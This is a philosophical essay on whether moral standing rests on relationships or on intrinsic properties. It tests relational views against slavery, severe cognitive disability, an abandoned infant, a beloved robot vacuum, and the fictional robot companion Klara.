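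A critic who holds the relational view can also point out conflicts among her society's practices. Curtis's dissent did this by relying on voting rights that states had granted and on Congress's refusal to insert the word "white" in the Articles of Confederation. This kind of argument is effective against people who accept no standard beyond those practices. But Curtis was defending the citizenship of free black people in states that had recognised it, and his argument does not help a slave in a state that had recognised no such rights.

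She can also urge her neighbours to get to know Scott, hoping they will come to see him differently. This might well persuade them more than a lecture on sentience would. But if standing consists in her society's recognition, "Sandford is wronging Scott" is false when she says it. It becomes true only if enough people come to believe it, so she would be asking her neighbours to start by believing a falsehood.

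Coeckelbergh's idea that declarations help to create moral status suggests another reading. Perhaps she is declaring Scott one of us, as a host might declare a stranger welcome, rather than reporting a fact about Scott. A declaration is not false, so she makes no mistake, but neither do the neighbours who decline to join in. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that only some statements about moral status will make sense within a given linguistic community. They offer this as reassurance that a relational view does not let people say just anything, but it is not reassuring in a slaveholding community, where her statement might be one of those that make no sense.

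Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would want her to condemn domination and call for mutual recognition instead, and she should. But she then has to explain to her neighbours why slaves are entitled to recognition. The natural answer is that slaves already matter, but she can't give that answer because she thinks recognition is what makes them matter.

### The charge that properties did the excluding

Relationalists can respond with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's complaint that people have used properties such as rationality to justify abuse. If so, slavery is a strange counterexample to the relational view, since slaveholders were relying on the view that moral standing depends on properties.

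The charge is more serious than their brief statement of it suggests. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people lack the ability to deliberate and are better off with a master, and later defenders of slavery and empire said similar things about Africans. By claiming that slaves could not reason, a master made their exclusion look like the result of a fact about them rather than of his own indifference, and left them to prove otherwise to judges who profited from excluding them. When someone like Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who became a writer, did prove otherwise, the judges could call him an exception or choose another property. People who take a relational approach ask from the start who is doing the classifying and why. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that this approach turns a "critical gaze" on those who judge, including us. Mosakas takes the worry seriously and discusses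 moral exclusion among the objections to his own view.

The historical part of the charge is only partly right. Taney did write of an "inferior order" of beings, and Sandford's plea relied on Scott's ancestry. But when Taney argued that black people were not part of "the people", he cited marriage laws, trade, public opinion and the conduct of the founders, all of which concern how white people had related to black people. He did not argue that Scott lacked reason or feeling. So one of the most famous denials of standing in American law is closer in form to a relational argument than to the properties schema. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would detest Taney's conclusions, but his argument shows that people can exclude others by appealing to relations.

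The charge is also in tension with their own account of how we come to talk about properties. If people "find" the properties only after deciding who counts, then Africans were excluded through domination, and claims about their inferiority came after the plantations, as an excuse for them. They can plausibly reply that an excuse helps keep a practice going. In that case, the properties view bears some blame for prolonging slavery, but much less than if it had been the cause.

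One way the excuses could be wrong is by making a false claim about who has a property. A slaveholder who says that Africans cannot reason is mistaken, and a supporter of the properties view can consistently say so. Müller writes that some of the worst atrocities in history rested on "wrongly claiming" that certain humans or other animals lacked rights. He can say "wrongly" because he thinks there was a fact about whether they had rights.

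A relationalist can also say that the slaveholder is mistaken about Africans, provided she accepts that there are facts about who can reason. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh make this unnecessarily hard by writing that what a thing is in itself is "forever inaccessible" and that we project onto it whatever we think it is. Taken literally, this means that the slaveholder projected stupidity onto Equiano and Equiano's readers projected intelligence. The relationalist would do better to say that people who dealt with Equiano on decent terms were better placed to see how intelligent he was. But on the constitutive view, slaves whom everyone knew to be intelligent would still lack standing until people treated them differently.

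Another fault is choosing the wrong property. Suppose a master says that only people who have studied geometry may be free. Most slaves had not studied it, so he may be right about the facts, but he is wrong to think that geometry matters. The bare properties schema does not rule out this error, because it allows any property, but a particular version of the view can. Singer, for example, bases standing on the capacity to suffer, so he can say that a whipping hurts a man just as much if he has never studied geometry. Philosophers who base standing on rationality instead have to say how much of it is required, and some answers will exclude people whom nobody should exclude.

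Relationalists are good at explaining why someone would choose geometry, since the choice protects the people who make it. This is a reason to suspect the choice, but it does not show that the choice is wrong, because people sometimes benefit from believing what is true. To show that it is wrong, the relationalist has to add that it leaves out people who count, but on the constitutive view, the slaves whom the master's society left out did not yet count.

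The remaining fault is that the criterion makes the exclusion correct by definition. According to Taney's formula, black people have whatever rights those in power choose to grant. Those in power therefore cannot be mistaken when they refuse, because their refusal makes it true that black people have no rights. Even a crude property criterion, such as having white skin, avoids this fault. A black man has no standing under it, but excluding him did not make him black, and we can still object that skin colour is irrelevant.

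A supporter of the properties view can object that Taney's formula, when applied to morality, bases a slave's standing on the very choices by other people that his standing is supposed to constrain. A relationalist who bases standing on her society's practices cannot make this objection, since the formula is a version of her own criterion. To criticise it, she must either restrict which relations count or hold, as Levinas does on Gunkel's reading, that another person's claim on us comes before our response.

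So the counter-charge gives us good reason to distrust property tests, especially when the people running them stand to gain from a negative result. That is a reason to test more carefully, to let the excluded speak for themselves, and to protect them while we are unsure, but it doesn't justify adopting a criterion under which the people who gain from exclusion can never be wrong about who has moral standing.

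### Slaves' ties with one another

The relationalist's best reply to the slavery cases is that slaves did stand in the right relationships, just not with their masters. Brown supports this with the case of a woman who died in 1786 aboard the *Hudibras*, a slave ship on its way to Grenada. The other women had gathered around her on deck in circles, the youngest girls nearest, to hear her sing and recite. When she died, they mourned her loudly and spoke to her body, asking her spirit to give their regards to friends in the other country. The crew ordered them below before they had finished mourning. The women protested so fiercely that the captain feared a revolt and let several of them watch as the sailors lowered her into the water.

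Brown also asks how slaves could have organised revolts such as Jamaica's Coromantee Wars of the 1760s and the Baptist War of 1831–32 if they had no social ties. On this evidence, the masters Patterson describes never isolated their slaves as fully as they intended. A relationalist can then say that slaves had standing because they recognised one another, and later because abolitionists recognised them too. Whether recognition among outcasts binds anyone else is disputed, but if it does, the relational view correctly implies that nearly every slave had moral standing.

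But it gives the verdict for a strange reason. In 1791 John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, hung a girl from the rigging and beat her so badly that she died. She had been too sick to dance when ordered. The ship's surgeon testified against Kimber at his murder trial, and the abolitionist William Wilberforce made her death widely known. The writer Saidiya Hartman, whose account Brown discusses, imagines that the other captives kept away from the girl because they feared her bad luck. Suppose they did, and that she had no friend on board.

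Wilberforce's concern came after she was dead. If it gave her standing only from then on, it came too late to make what Kimber did a wrong to her. A relationalist could say that later concern gives her standing retroactively, at the time of the beating. But then whether Kimber wronged her in 1791 depended on whether the surgeon would later decide to talk. Either way, the relational account of when her standing began or what settled it has little to do with why it was wrong to beat her.

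The abolitionists took up the girl's case because they thought that Kimber had done something terrible to her. Their concern was a response to the wrong, so it cannot also have made the beating a wrong.

Relying on slaves' ties with one another raises a further problem. Natal alienation was itself among the worst harms of slavery. Traders took captives from their families, and masters sold children away from their mothers. If a captive's standing came from those who loved her, then the more completely a trader cut her off from them, the less he could wrong her afterwards. He could wrong her least if he left her among strangers who could not speak to her and did not care about her.

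Relationships explain some of the wrongs of slavery. Selling a child wronged his mother partly because she loved him, and interrupting the funeral on the *Hudibras* wronged the women partly because they were saying goodbye to a friend. But these explanations assume that the mother and the mourners could be wronged at all. A master who separated a pair of candlesticks that had stood together for fifty years would not have wronged either of them, because candlesticks cannot be wronged.

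## Disabled people and the limits of both views

Slaveholders who claimed that Africans could not reason were wrong about the facts, so a supporter of the properties view can easily explain why slaves had full standing. People with severe cognitive disabilities are a harder case, because some of them may really lack the capacity to reason or to think of themselves as having a future. If full standing requires such a capacity, those who lack it do not have full standing.

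It is wrong to kill someone with full moral standing, the highest degree, even to save several others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, most philosophers who first raised doubts about who has full standing were writing about animals or abortion and used disabled people as test cases. The doubts do not concern people who cannot see or walk, and few philosophers extend them to people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, defines the disputed group as human beings who are conscious but whose cognitive abilities and inborn potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. It is very hard to establish that a particular person belongs to this group, since tests can miss the abilities of someone who does not speak.

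Relational accounts look attractive here because parents do not usually wait for evidence of rationality before they love a child. But people have often abandoned disabled people, and have sometimes killed them. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the staff of Nazi Germany's T4 programme gassed 70,273 disabled people from hospitals and care institutions, according to the programme's own records, cited by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Institutions filled in a form for each patient, recording what work the patient could do and whether anyone visited regularly. Medical assessors used the forms to decide who would die, usually without meeting the patient. A patient could therefore be judged poorly on both ability and social ties. Defenders of the properties view and of the relational view both have to explain why killing such a patient was as grave a wrong as killing anyone else.

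### McMahan's argument from individual capacities

The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends "moral individualism", a term he takes from James Rachels. It is the view that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics and not on the groups he belongs to. The argument of McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Only intrinsic properties, which a being has apart from its relations to others, can give it a standing that everyone has reason to respect.
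2. Some human beings have no intrinsic property relevant to standing that certain animals lack.
3. So those human beings have no higher standing than those animals.

Most people resist the conclusion. They think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but McMahan points out that nobody would suggest killing a disabled human being for this purpose, even one whose abilities were lower than the chimpanzee's. He thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. He adds that the philosophers who introduced the comparison took the standing of disabled people for granted and wanted to criticise the treatment of animals. McMahan himself thinks we need to revise our beliefs about both animals and disabled people, but our beliefs about animals more.

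He supports the claim about intrinsic properties by imagining Martians who are moral agents. If humans owe one another special regard because they are fellow humans, Martians would not share this duty, since they are not related to us in that way. They would have to treat severely disabled people well only for the sake of those people's relatives, much as they would have to respect our attachment to our pets.

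Some philosophers reply that every human being belongs to a kind whose nature is rational, and that this is enough for full standing. McMahan answers by imagining that all human beings are sinful by nature and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God made one woman without sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. A just God would not send her to hell merely because her kind is sinful. If we should judge her by what she herself is like, it is hard to see why we should judge people by the nature of their kind when that favours them.

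The claim that only intrinsic properties matter is more open to doubt. Delon (2015) complains in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* that moral individualists never defend it directly. He points out that a Vermeer is valuable partly because of its history, and that everyone, not only its owner, has reason not to destroy it. So relations can give reasons that hold for everyone. But Delon accepts that we owe nothing to a painting, since it has no welfare to harm. His example leaves open whether a relation could turn something into a being we can wrong.

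### Kittay's reply from social relations

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, replies to McMahan partly by arguing that he misdescribes people like Sesha. *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status* (Martinič, 2025) quotes passages in which Kittay calls Sesha "enormously responsive" and describes her deep relationships with her family and long-standing carers. Kittay rejects the comparison with dogs, writing that what Sesha does is "humanly imperfect, not canine perfect". She doubts that we can say with any certainty that a particular human has only an animal's abilities. McMahan thinks such people probably exist, since human brains develop to every degree between those that cannot support consciousness and those of typical adults.

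Kittay is surely right that philosophers should be careful when describing people they have not met. But Sesha's responsiveness and love for her family are her own capacities, so a supporter of the properties view can accept this correction. The view could still exclude someone who has these capacities to a much smaller degree.

The other part of Kittay's reply denies that only intrinsic properties matter. It can be put in four steps:

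1. A social relation is a place in a web of relationships, and social practices give it its meaning and its duties. It does not require continuing contact between two conscious people.
2. Parenthood is such a relation, and a parent's duties do not depend on how clever the child is.
3. Parents cannot carry out these duties unless the rest of society also treats their child as someone who matters.
4. So being someone's child gives a person a claim on everybody, and every human being is someone's child.

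Kittay thinks of humanity as a family and denies that this is a prejudice like racism. She argues that racists claim their own group has superior traits, so searching for the properties that separate "us" from "them" is closer to racism than loyalty to fellow human beings is.

The last step of Kittay's argument is the weakest. If Sesha's mother cannot look after her without help from doctors and teachers, society has a reason to provide that help, but the duty might be indirect, owed to her mother. Kittay needs the stronger claim that society owes the help to Sesha herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on moral status raises a related doubt about whether Kittay thinks a special relationship can somehow give reasons to people outside it.

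McMahan also asks why the human family should exclude animals. He quotes a memoir in which George Pitcher calls the two stray dogs that he and his partner took in "our surrogate children". McMahan thinks these dogs entered more deeply into human life than some profoundly disabled people can. Kittay answers that no dog could be her daughter, with everything that being a daughter involves. Häyry (2016) argues in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* that relations alone do not support this boundary, since some people care for sick pets and mourn them as they would a relative. He thinks Kittay's argument depends on her prior conviction that all humans belong and no animals do. That conviction may be correct, but the relational account was supposed to explain it.

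### Being raised as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014), in *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status*, ask why a baby has higher standing than a dog with similar cognitive abilities. Their answer draws on how people learn. A beginner at the piano who slowly picks out the notes of a tune is not simply playing badly. Because she is trying to master the instrument, she is already doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does. Their argument applies this idea to babies:

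1. Sophisticated capacities, such as the capacity to reason about what to do, raise a being's standing.
2. Someone who cannot yet do a sophisticated activity can do an incomplete version of it, guided by a mentor who wants her to learn.
3. A baby who smiles back when her father smiles is doing an incomplete version of following a rule, provided that it is reasonable for him to aim at her becoming a reasoning person and that such games are a feasible means to it.
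4. The capacity for the incomplete activity has the same type of value as the capacity for the complete one.
5. So the baby's capacity raises her standing too.

They extend the argument to many people who will never reason. A carer ought to want the person in her care to flourish, and they hold that human flourishing includes developing sophisticated capacities. Even if the carer knows the person will never develop them, she can use this ideal as a standard for choosing the next best aim, such as teaching the person to take turns. A dog can flourish fully without reasoning, so its owner doesn't need such a standard.

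This account bases a baby's higher standing on her capacity to be brought up in this way, which she has even if nobody is bringing her up, so it is less relational than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this capacity to the capacity to play a squash match, which belongs to the player although she needs an opponent to use it.

Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, object that the person-rearing account depends on a theory of flourishing, which will have to appeal either to a norm for the species or to the individual's own potential. Both options seem problematic. A species norm brings back the idea that we should judge an individual by what is typical of her kind. If the standard is instead the individual's own potential, someone who could never have learned to reason may flourish without reasoning, as a dog does,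 and the carer's standard no longer applies to her. The account also excludes people who cannot imitate activities such as reasoning even in a rudimentary way. It shows that incomplete capacities raise moral standing, but not that they raise it to the level of other human beings.

### An infant nobody cares for

Imagine a girl with a severe cognitive disability whose parents leave her at the hospital and never ask about her again. She cries when she is hungry and settles when she is warm, but she will never speak or reason. She lives in an understaffed institution, where a worker props a bottle beside her four times a day while thinking about something else. Nobody has given her a name. One night he decides the bottles are too much trouble and stops bringing them.

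The worker clearly wrongs the girl. But if standing comes from being loved or recognised, she has none, and she could satisfy Noddings's reciprocity condition only if somebody gave her care to respond to. She also lacks the indirect protection that other disabled people get from their relatives, because there is nobody whose feelings the worker has to consider. McMahan makes the same objection to standing based on recognition with a historical example, in discussing Stephen Mulhall, who like Kittay appeals to a shared human life. He argues that if our practices confer standing, then disabled people had less of it in the recent past, when society hid most of them away in "dismal institutions".

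Kittay could reply that the girl is still some mother's child. She uses this saying to remind us that an enemy or a homeless man is human when we have stopped seeing him that way, and it may well succeed. Whether it protects the girl depends on what counts as mothering. Kittay says that mothering is caring for someone dependent, regardless of sex or biology, and that one is a mother's child "only because another person is someone who mothered one". Nobody has mothered this girl. Any child who survives infancy has presumably had some care, but bottles from a distracted worker are hardly mothering, and a newborn left in a doorway has not had even those. Read this way, the reply still makes a child's standing depend on what other people do.

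If a mother is a woman who gives birth, nobody can change the fact that the girl had one. But kittens have mothers too, so it must matter that the girl's mother was human, which makes the reply an appeal to kinship.

A better reading of the saying may be that the girl deserves the care a mother's child deserves, whether or not she gets it, because she is vulnerable and needs it. Martinič attributes to Kittay the view that every human being is worthy of dignity as a vulnerable being. On this reading, the girl's standing does not depend on how anyone treats her, but it does depend on facts about her, chiefly that she has needs and can suffer. Delon counts vulnerability as a relational property, and how easily someone comes to harm does depend partly on her surroundings. But the worker can make the girl suffer only because she is able to feel. Animals can suffer too, and Martinič argues that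 Kittay's approach should extend to them.

A relationalist could instead appeal to kinship itself. Thomas Scanlon, for example, writes that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" is a strong reason to give it the same status as other humans. This relation holds whether or not anyone cares about it. The father who walked out of the hospital is still the girl's father, which helps explain why he wronged her in a way that a stranger did not. Nothing people do after her birth can change the fact that she was born to humans, so the exclusion objection does not refute this version of the relational view.

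McMahan doubts that membership of a species matters in itself. The tie between parent and child is close and personal, but two members of a species may share nothing except biology, as may two members of a race. Another objection is that kinship among humans gives reasons only to humans, so a Martian who found the girl might have no reason to spare her beyond whatever he owed to any creature that can suffer.

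Some philosophers accept this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams held that humans can judge the rest of the world only in terms of human concerns, since there is no neutral point of view from which to rank its inhabitants. His position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must give up the idea that the girl has a standing that every moral agent must respect.

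One could try to show that the Martian has duties to the girl by saying that she belongs to a species for which rationality is the norm. If "the norm" means what is usual, her standing could again depend on what people do. McMahan imagines scientists who create enough highly intelligent chimpanzees to outnumber the ordinary ones. The ordinary chimpanzees would then gain standing even though nothing about them had changed. Defenders avoid this result by saying that the norm is not statistical, but they still have to explain why a capacity that is normal for her species should give standing to a girl who lacks it.

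Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could not easily adopt either version. Being human by birth is a biological classification that does not depend on how anyone meets the girl or talks about her.

Finally, a relationalist might say that someone ought to enter into a relationship with the girl. This is true, but we can ask for whose sake. If the worker ought to care for her for her own sake, she already matters before he does so, and the relationship does not create her standing. If he ought to do it to become a kinder man or to support a caring society, his duty is not owed to her and gives her no standing.

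On Tannenbaum and Jaworska's view, by contrast, the girl may have a claim to be raised because she herself can respond to a carer. Her standing does not depend on anyone becoming her carer, but it may depend partly on what other people know how to do, because playing and practising with her must be a feasible means to some reasonable aim. With better teaching methods, the account could cover more disabled children, even if the children themselves had not changed.

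Relationships also affect what we can know about a cognitively disabled person. People who work with cognitively disabled people report that they discern more wishes and moods the longer they spend with them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that treating someone as able to respond can help her become able to. A child whom everyone neglects may therefore seem less capable than she is, and may also fail to develop abilities she could have had. This is a strong reason to presume that every human being has full standing, but it depends on the limits of our evidence about people's capacities and would weaken if we had reliable tests.

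### What sentience secures

If sentience is enough for standing, we can easily explain why the worker wrongs the girl. She feels hunger, so everyone, including a Martian, has a reason to feed her for her own sake, whether or not anyone loves her. Warren makes a similar point about rights in general, calling them a "moral floor" that still binds us where caring relationships are missing or have broken down.

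Views that require more than sentience for full standing have more trouble. To explain why killing a newborn is worse than a late abortion, McMahan considers the bonds that quickly form between infants and their parents, but concedes that some parents do not form them. According to Häyry, McMahan finally relies mainly on the fact that other people can take over the care of an infant. This gives little protection to a girl whom nobody will take. Häyry remarks that practically no one thinks we may kill healthy babies because their families and communities have abandoned them.

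However, sentience may not give the girl the same standing as other human beings. Some philosophers hold that it gives only basic standing and that more sophisticated capacities give higher standing, which would place the girl below most people. Others hold that all sentient beings have equal standing, so her pain counts as much as the same amount of pain in anyone else. But this view also gives a dog the same standing as the girl and her doctors.

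Equal standing also need not mean equal protection from death. Many who take this view explain why killing a person is worse than killing a bird by saying that death is worse for a being who can plan for the future. By the same reasoning, the girl loses less by dying than most people do, and perhaps no more than a dog does. People commonly think that she has the same standing as other humans and a higher standing than any dog. Sentience cannot support both beliefs, because dogs are sentient too.

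Someone who grounds moral standing in sentience can accept this result and argue that we should treat animals much better, as McMahan does. She could refuse to kill either the girl or a chimpanzee for organs. But suppose both are trapped in a fire, with equally good lives ahead of them, and she can save only one. Their standing gives her no reason to choose the girl. Her kinship with the girl as a fellow human might give her a reason, but it would not raise the girl's standing above the chimpanzee's.

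## The loved vacuum robot and the ignored stranger

An abandoned infant has too few of the relationships that could give her standing on a relational account. A machine can have plenty of them. If standing grows with a being's ties to others, a machine that many people love may matter more than a person whom nobody knows. This is the ranking problem, and it runs as follows:

1. A being's moral standing depends only on its ties to others, and more or stronger ties give it higher standing.
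2. Some machines have more and stronger ties to others than some human beings have.
3. So those machines have higher standing than those human beings.
4. But they do not.
5. So line 1 is false.

Line 2 is probably true already, since people easily grow fond of machines and some people have nobody. Line 4 is hard to deny. So a relationalist has to change line 1, which she could do in several ways.

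### Dusty and the man at the fence

Suppose a family adores its robot vacuum, Dusty. One night the river floods their street. Dusty is stuck in the hall, and a man nobody in town knows is clinging to the garden fence. There is time to save only one.

We can rate the strength of each tie from 0 to 10, using invented numbers. The daughter's tie to Dusty is a 9, her mother's a 6, her brother's a 5 and her father's a 4. The man has either no ties or a single tie of 2, to a neighbour who has seen him from her window and feels sorry for him. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh might object to measuring relationships at all. But if relations confer standing, standing must depend on them in some way, and we can work out what follows from a few simple rules.

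| How standing depends on ties | Dusty | The man, with no ties | The man, with one tie of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, and any tie is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing, and it takes a tie of at least 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength of the strongest tie | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined strength of all ties | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Number of ties | 4 | 0 | 1 |

If the man has no ties, Dusty ranks higher under every rule. If the neighbour has noticed him, he and Dusty are equal under the rule that any tie is enough, and Dusty still ranks higher under the others. Dusty has more ties than the man, and its weakest tie is stronger than his only one. So any rule based only on ties that never lowers a being's standing for having more or stronger ones must rank Dusty at least as high as him.

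The man could overtake Dusty if more people looked out of their windows. If we count ties, five onlookers are enough. If we add up the strength of the ties, and each onlooker's tie has strength 2, he needs thirteen. If only the strongest tie matters, no number of mildly concerned onlookers is enough. It is hard to believe that his claim to rescue depends on how busy the street is. And if the daughter posts videos of Dusty and ten thousand people become fond of it, Dusty will outrank nearly everyone in the town under the rule that counts ties.

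All-or-nothing standing avoids these absurd totals. If any tie is enough for standing, one sympathetic neighbour makes the man Dusty's equal, and no number of followers can put Dusty above him. But equal standing is still a bad result, because if nothing else distinguished the two, it would be fair to choose between them by tossing a coin.

It isn't clear which rule Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would choose. Coeckelbergh's remark that a robot's standing "grows within the moral relation" may mean that standing increases as a relationship deepens, or only that it begins there.

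A relationalist can avoid the exclusion objection by dropping the claim that relations are necessary for standing, but this does not solve the ranking problem. Suppose sentience gives the man 10 points and ties add to that. Under the combined-strength rule he then has 10 or 12 points, and Dusty still has 24. A mixed view therefore needs another rule, for example that a thing without a mind never ranks above a being with one, however many ties it has. Mosakas's hybrid approach could include such a rule, because he reserves moral status for conscious beings.

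### Müller's pencils

Müller attacks the relational view with a humbler object. He uses "feel responsibility towards" as shorthand for the responses that create moral status on that view, and reconstructs the argument for robots like this:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

The argument is valid, and Müller grants that line 2 is often true. But he also likes nice pencils and expects himself and others to treat them with care and respect. So he puts "pencils" in place of "robots", and it follows that pencils have moral status. He calls this conclusion "pretty close to absurd" and blames line 1, which gives moral status to anything he happens to care about.

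A relationalist can reply that she meant the practices of whole communities, not the whims of one person. Coeckelbergh, for instance, focuses on a community's language and habits. Müller therefore imagines a society that worships pencils. He thinks its members can fairly demand that outsiders respect their pencils and customs, but not that outsiders conclude that pencils have moral status.

He also considers adding a condition of reflective endorsement to line 1, so that something has moral status if I feel responsibility towards it and, on reflection, want to feel it. This would exclude attachments that people regret, such as a fondness for a gadget that they later attribute to clever advertising. But a collector can reflect on his love of pencils and be glad of it, and Dusty's family can talk it over and decide that they like being people who love their vacuum cleaner. All four ties then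 pass the test, and Dusty's scores stay the same. The condition could even harm the man at the fence, because the neighbour might decide on reflection that she would rather not feel responsible for strangers.

Not everyone will find it absurd that pencils could have moral status. Müller quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who defines a moral patient as "something a society deems itself responsible for preserving the wellbeing of" and says that we already treat particular books and flags this way. Someone who accepts this definition can say that pencils would have moral status among the worshippers, though perhaps only a little. The ranking problem is harder to answer. If a million people worship the same pencil, it has a million ties, so a rule that counts ties gives it a great deal of standing.

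Müller's own explanation is that we should respect a treasured object because of its owner's standing, and this fits Dusty well. Losing Dusty would sadden the family, so the flood presents an easy choice between four people's sadness and a man's life. If ten thousand people had followed Dusty online, someone who simply adds up harms might find that their combined disappointment outweighed the man's death. That problem comes from adding small harms together, and it would arise equally if a cancelled concert had disappointed the same people.

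### Reasons for the family and reasons for everyone

Partiality means giving special weight to those one is close to. One of Mosakas's five objections to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh is a "problem of partiality", which he treats separately from social isolation and relativism.

Partiality is easy to see in how people treat animals. Delon points out that people name and cherish pet mice, handle laboratory mice carefully but in batches before killing them, and destroy mice they regard as pests. These mice have much the same capacities. If relationships determine moral standing, the pet has far more standing than the pest, and treating them so differently is consistent.

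Coeckelbergh hopes that comparing relationships will make us more critical of them. He proposes studying and evaluating how people relate to pigs in meat production, and comparing this with how they relate to pets. Mosakas thinks this is the closest Coeckelbergh gets to explaining how his approach would work in practice. The comparison shows that people treat pigs worse than pets, but to conclude that pigs deserve better, we need a standard that does not come from the relationships we are comparing.

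Still, a good deal of partiality is reasonable. Nobody blames a father for buying shoes for his own children first. But it matters whose reasons his attachment affects. Agent-relative reasons hold only for particular people, while agent-neutral reasons hold for everyone. If the daughter has promised her brother that she will charge Dusty, she has a reason to do it that the postman lacks. The drowning man's fear gives everyone a reason to help him, including the family, the postman and a passing tourist.

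McMahan uses this distinction to deny that attachment gives a being standing. On Delon's reconstruction, the argument is roughly this:

1. If a being has moral standing, everyone has a reason to treat it well for its own sake.
2. An attachment to a being gives such a reason only to the person who is attached.
3. So attachment does not give a being moral standing.

Jaworska and Tannenbaum's general entry on moral status in the Stanford Encyclopedia treats a mother's special reason to protect her child in the same way.

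The argument explains why adding up Dusty's ties is a mistake. The daughter's tie of 9 gives her a reason, but it does not give the postman a reason of strength 9, and the total of 24 does not measure a reason that anybody has.

Delon denies line 2. He argues that parents can look after their children only if schools, hospitals and neighbours support them and recognise that they should put their own children first. A parent's special reason therefore gives other people a reason to enable the parent to act on it. Delon adds that we owe this to the child as well as to the parent. He says the same about pets. If he neglected his cat, he would wrong her, and anyone else would have a reason to prevent this or at least to blame him.

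Delon is right that other people's attachments give us obligations. But they don't give moral standing to Dusty, a vacuum cleaner that, like a painting, has no welfare to harm. On Delon's view, too, a tie can't give a vacuum cleaner standing, though it can change what people owe a cat.

His argument also does not show that everybody must rank a loved being above an unloved one. We can help people act on their attachments without acting as if we shared them. Suppose a firefighter finds two girls in a burning house, one with a father waiting outside and one with no family. The firefighter should let the father hold his daughter as soon as it is safe, because he has a special reason to comfort her, but she does not have to carry his daughter out first.

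### What we owe and who counts

A relationalist might use this distinction to defend her view, saying that relations determine what we owe a being but not whether it counts or how much. A woman owes her father hospital visits that she does not owe the man in the next bed, yet both men count equally. Warren supports this kind of division in a passage that Delon quotes, where she writes that many of our obligations depend on promises, personal relationships, laws and past wrongs as well as on moral status. On this view, loving Dusty could at most increase what the family owes it, and would not place it above the man at the fence.

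This solves the ranking problem, but only because relations no longer decide who counts. Something else must decide that, and the obvious candidates are properties such as sentience. The relationalist could instead say that some minimal relation decides who counts and that its strength decides how much we owe. But then her rule for who counts is all-or-nothing again. The man counts equally with Dusty if the neighbour has noticed him, but not at all if nobody has.

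Delon rejects the division for a different reason. He thinks moral status consists of obligations, so describing what people owe a being already describes its status. He may be right, but having more obligations in its favour does not make a being rank higher. The woman owes her father a visit that she does not owe the man in the next bed, and if that man has no family, nobody owes him one in the same way. Yet a doctor deciding which of them to treat first should not count this against him. When we ask who ranks higher, we are asking about the obligations that bind everyone, and the lonely patient has the same claim on the doctor as anybody else.

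Many people think parents may save their own child before a stranger's, even though the children have equal standing. Could the daughter save Dusty first on similar grounds, whatever its standing?

Delon's account of reasonable partiality suggests that she could not. He thinks partiality is reasonable because special relationships help everyone in them flourish. He also warns that a more radical partiality would let people discount an animal out of disgust or self-interest. A parent and child can both flourish through their relationship, but Dusty cannot flourish, so the only remaining consideration is the family's pleasure in owning it, which matters very little compared with a man's life.

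### Klara and Josie

A vacuum cleaner contributes little to a relationship, so we might expect a better result from an account based on what a machine can contribute. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) develops such an account from *ubuntu*, an African idea usually translated as "humanness". According to this idea, one becomes a person through relationships with others. "Person" here means a being with high moral standing, and human beings do not qualify automatically. A person must be able to commune with others and must show virtues such as kindness and loyalty.

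Their main example is Klara, the robot companion of a sick girl called Josie in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is a loyal friend to Josie and wins her family's affection, so on this account Klara is a person.

Dusty has no virtues, and Jecker and Atuire call a robotic vacuum "a mere object" with purely instrumental value. But soldiers in Iraq gave medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them, and Jecker and Atuire say that these robots, unlike toasters, were not mere objects because they served their communities honourably. Dusty also serves its household, and a bomb-disposal robot shows no more kindness than a vacuum cleaner. The main difference seems to be the importance of the work and how the soldiers felt about the machines. If feelings like theirs can make a machine more than an object, Dusty's family could ask why their feelings for Dusty don't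 do the same.

Suppose someone can save either Klara or Josie, but not both. Jecker and Atuire hold that he should save Josie, other things being equal, and that a robot in his place should do the same. They reject the argument that humans may favour one another as members of a "human family", because robots could then claim a similar right to favour robots. They argue instead that their account is human-centred, since it bases a being's moral standing on how well that being can relate to humans.

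They then imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human could, and consider three ways to rank it. If it ranks below humans, we should always save the human when other things are equal. If it ranks equal to them, we should sometimes choose at random, and if it ranks above them, we should sometimes save the robot. They rank it below humans, since they take our standpoint to be a human one.

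This gives the answer most people want, but the account does not support it. If standing reflects how well a being relates to humans, and Klara-Q+ does this better than anyone, then Klara-Q+ should have the highest standing. Our human standpoint may explain why the test is about relating to humans, but not why humans should come first even when a robot does better on it.

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objected that choosing a human over a robot that does equally well on the test is mere prejudice in favour of our species. In *Two Steps Forward*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) reply that we should prefer humans because "we are human", which connects us to one another in morally significant ways. They add that aliens with no relation to humans would lack this reason and "might reasonably judge differently".

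Their reason is agent-relative. It may justify a human rescuer in saving Josie, but it does not show that Josie has higher standing than Klara. It also does not explain why a robot should save Josie, since the robot is not human. And it is hard to distinguish from the appeal to the human family that they rejected in their original paper.

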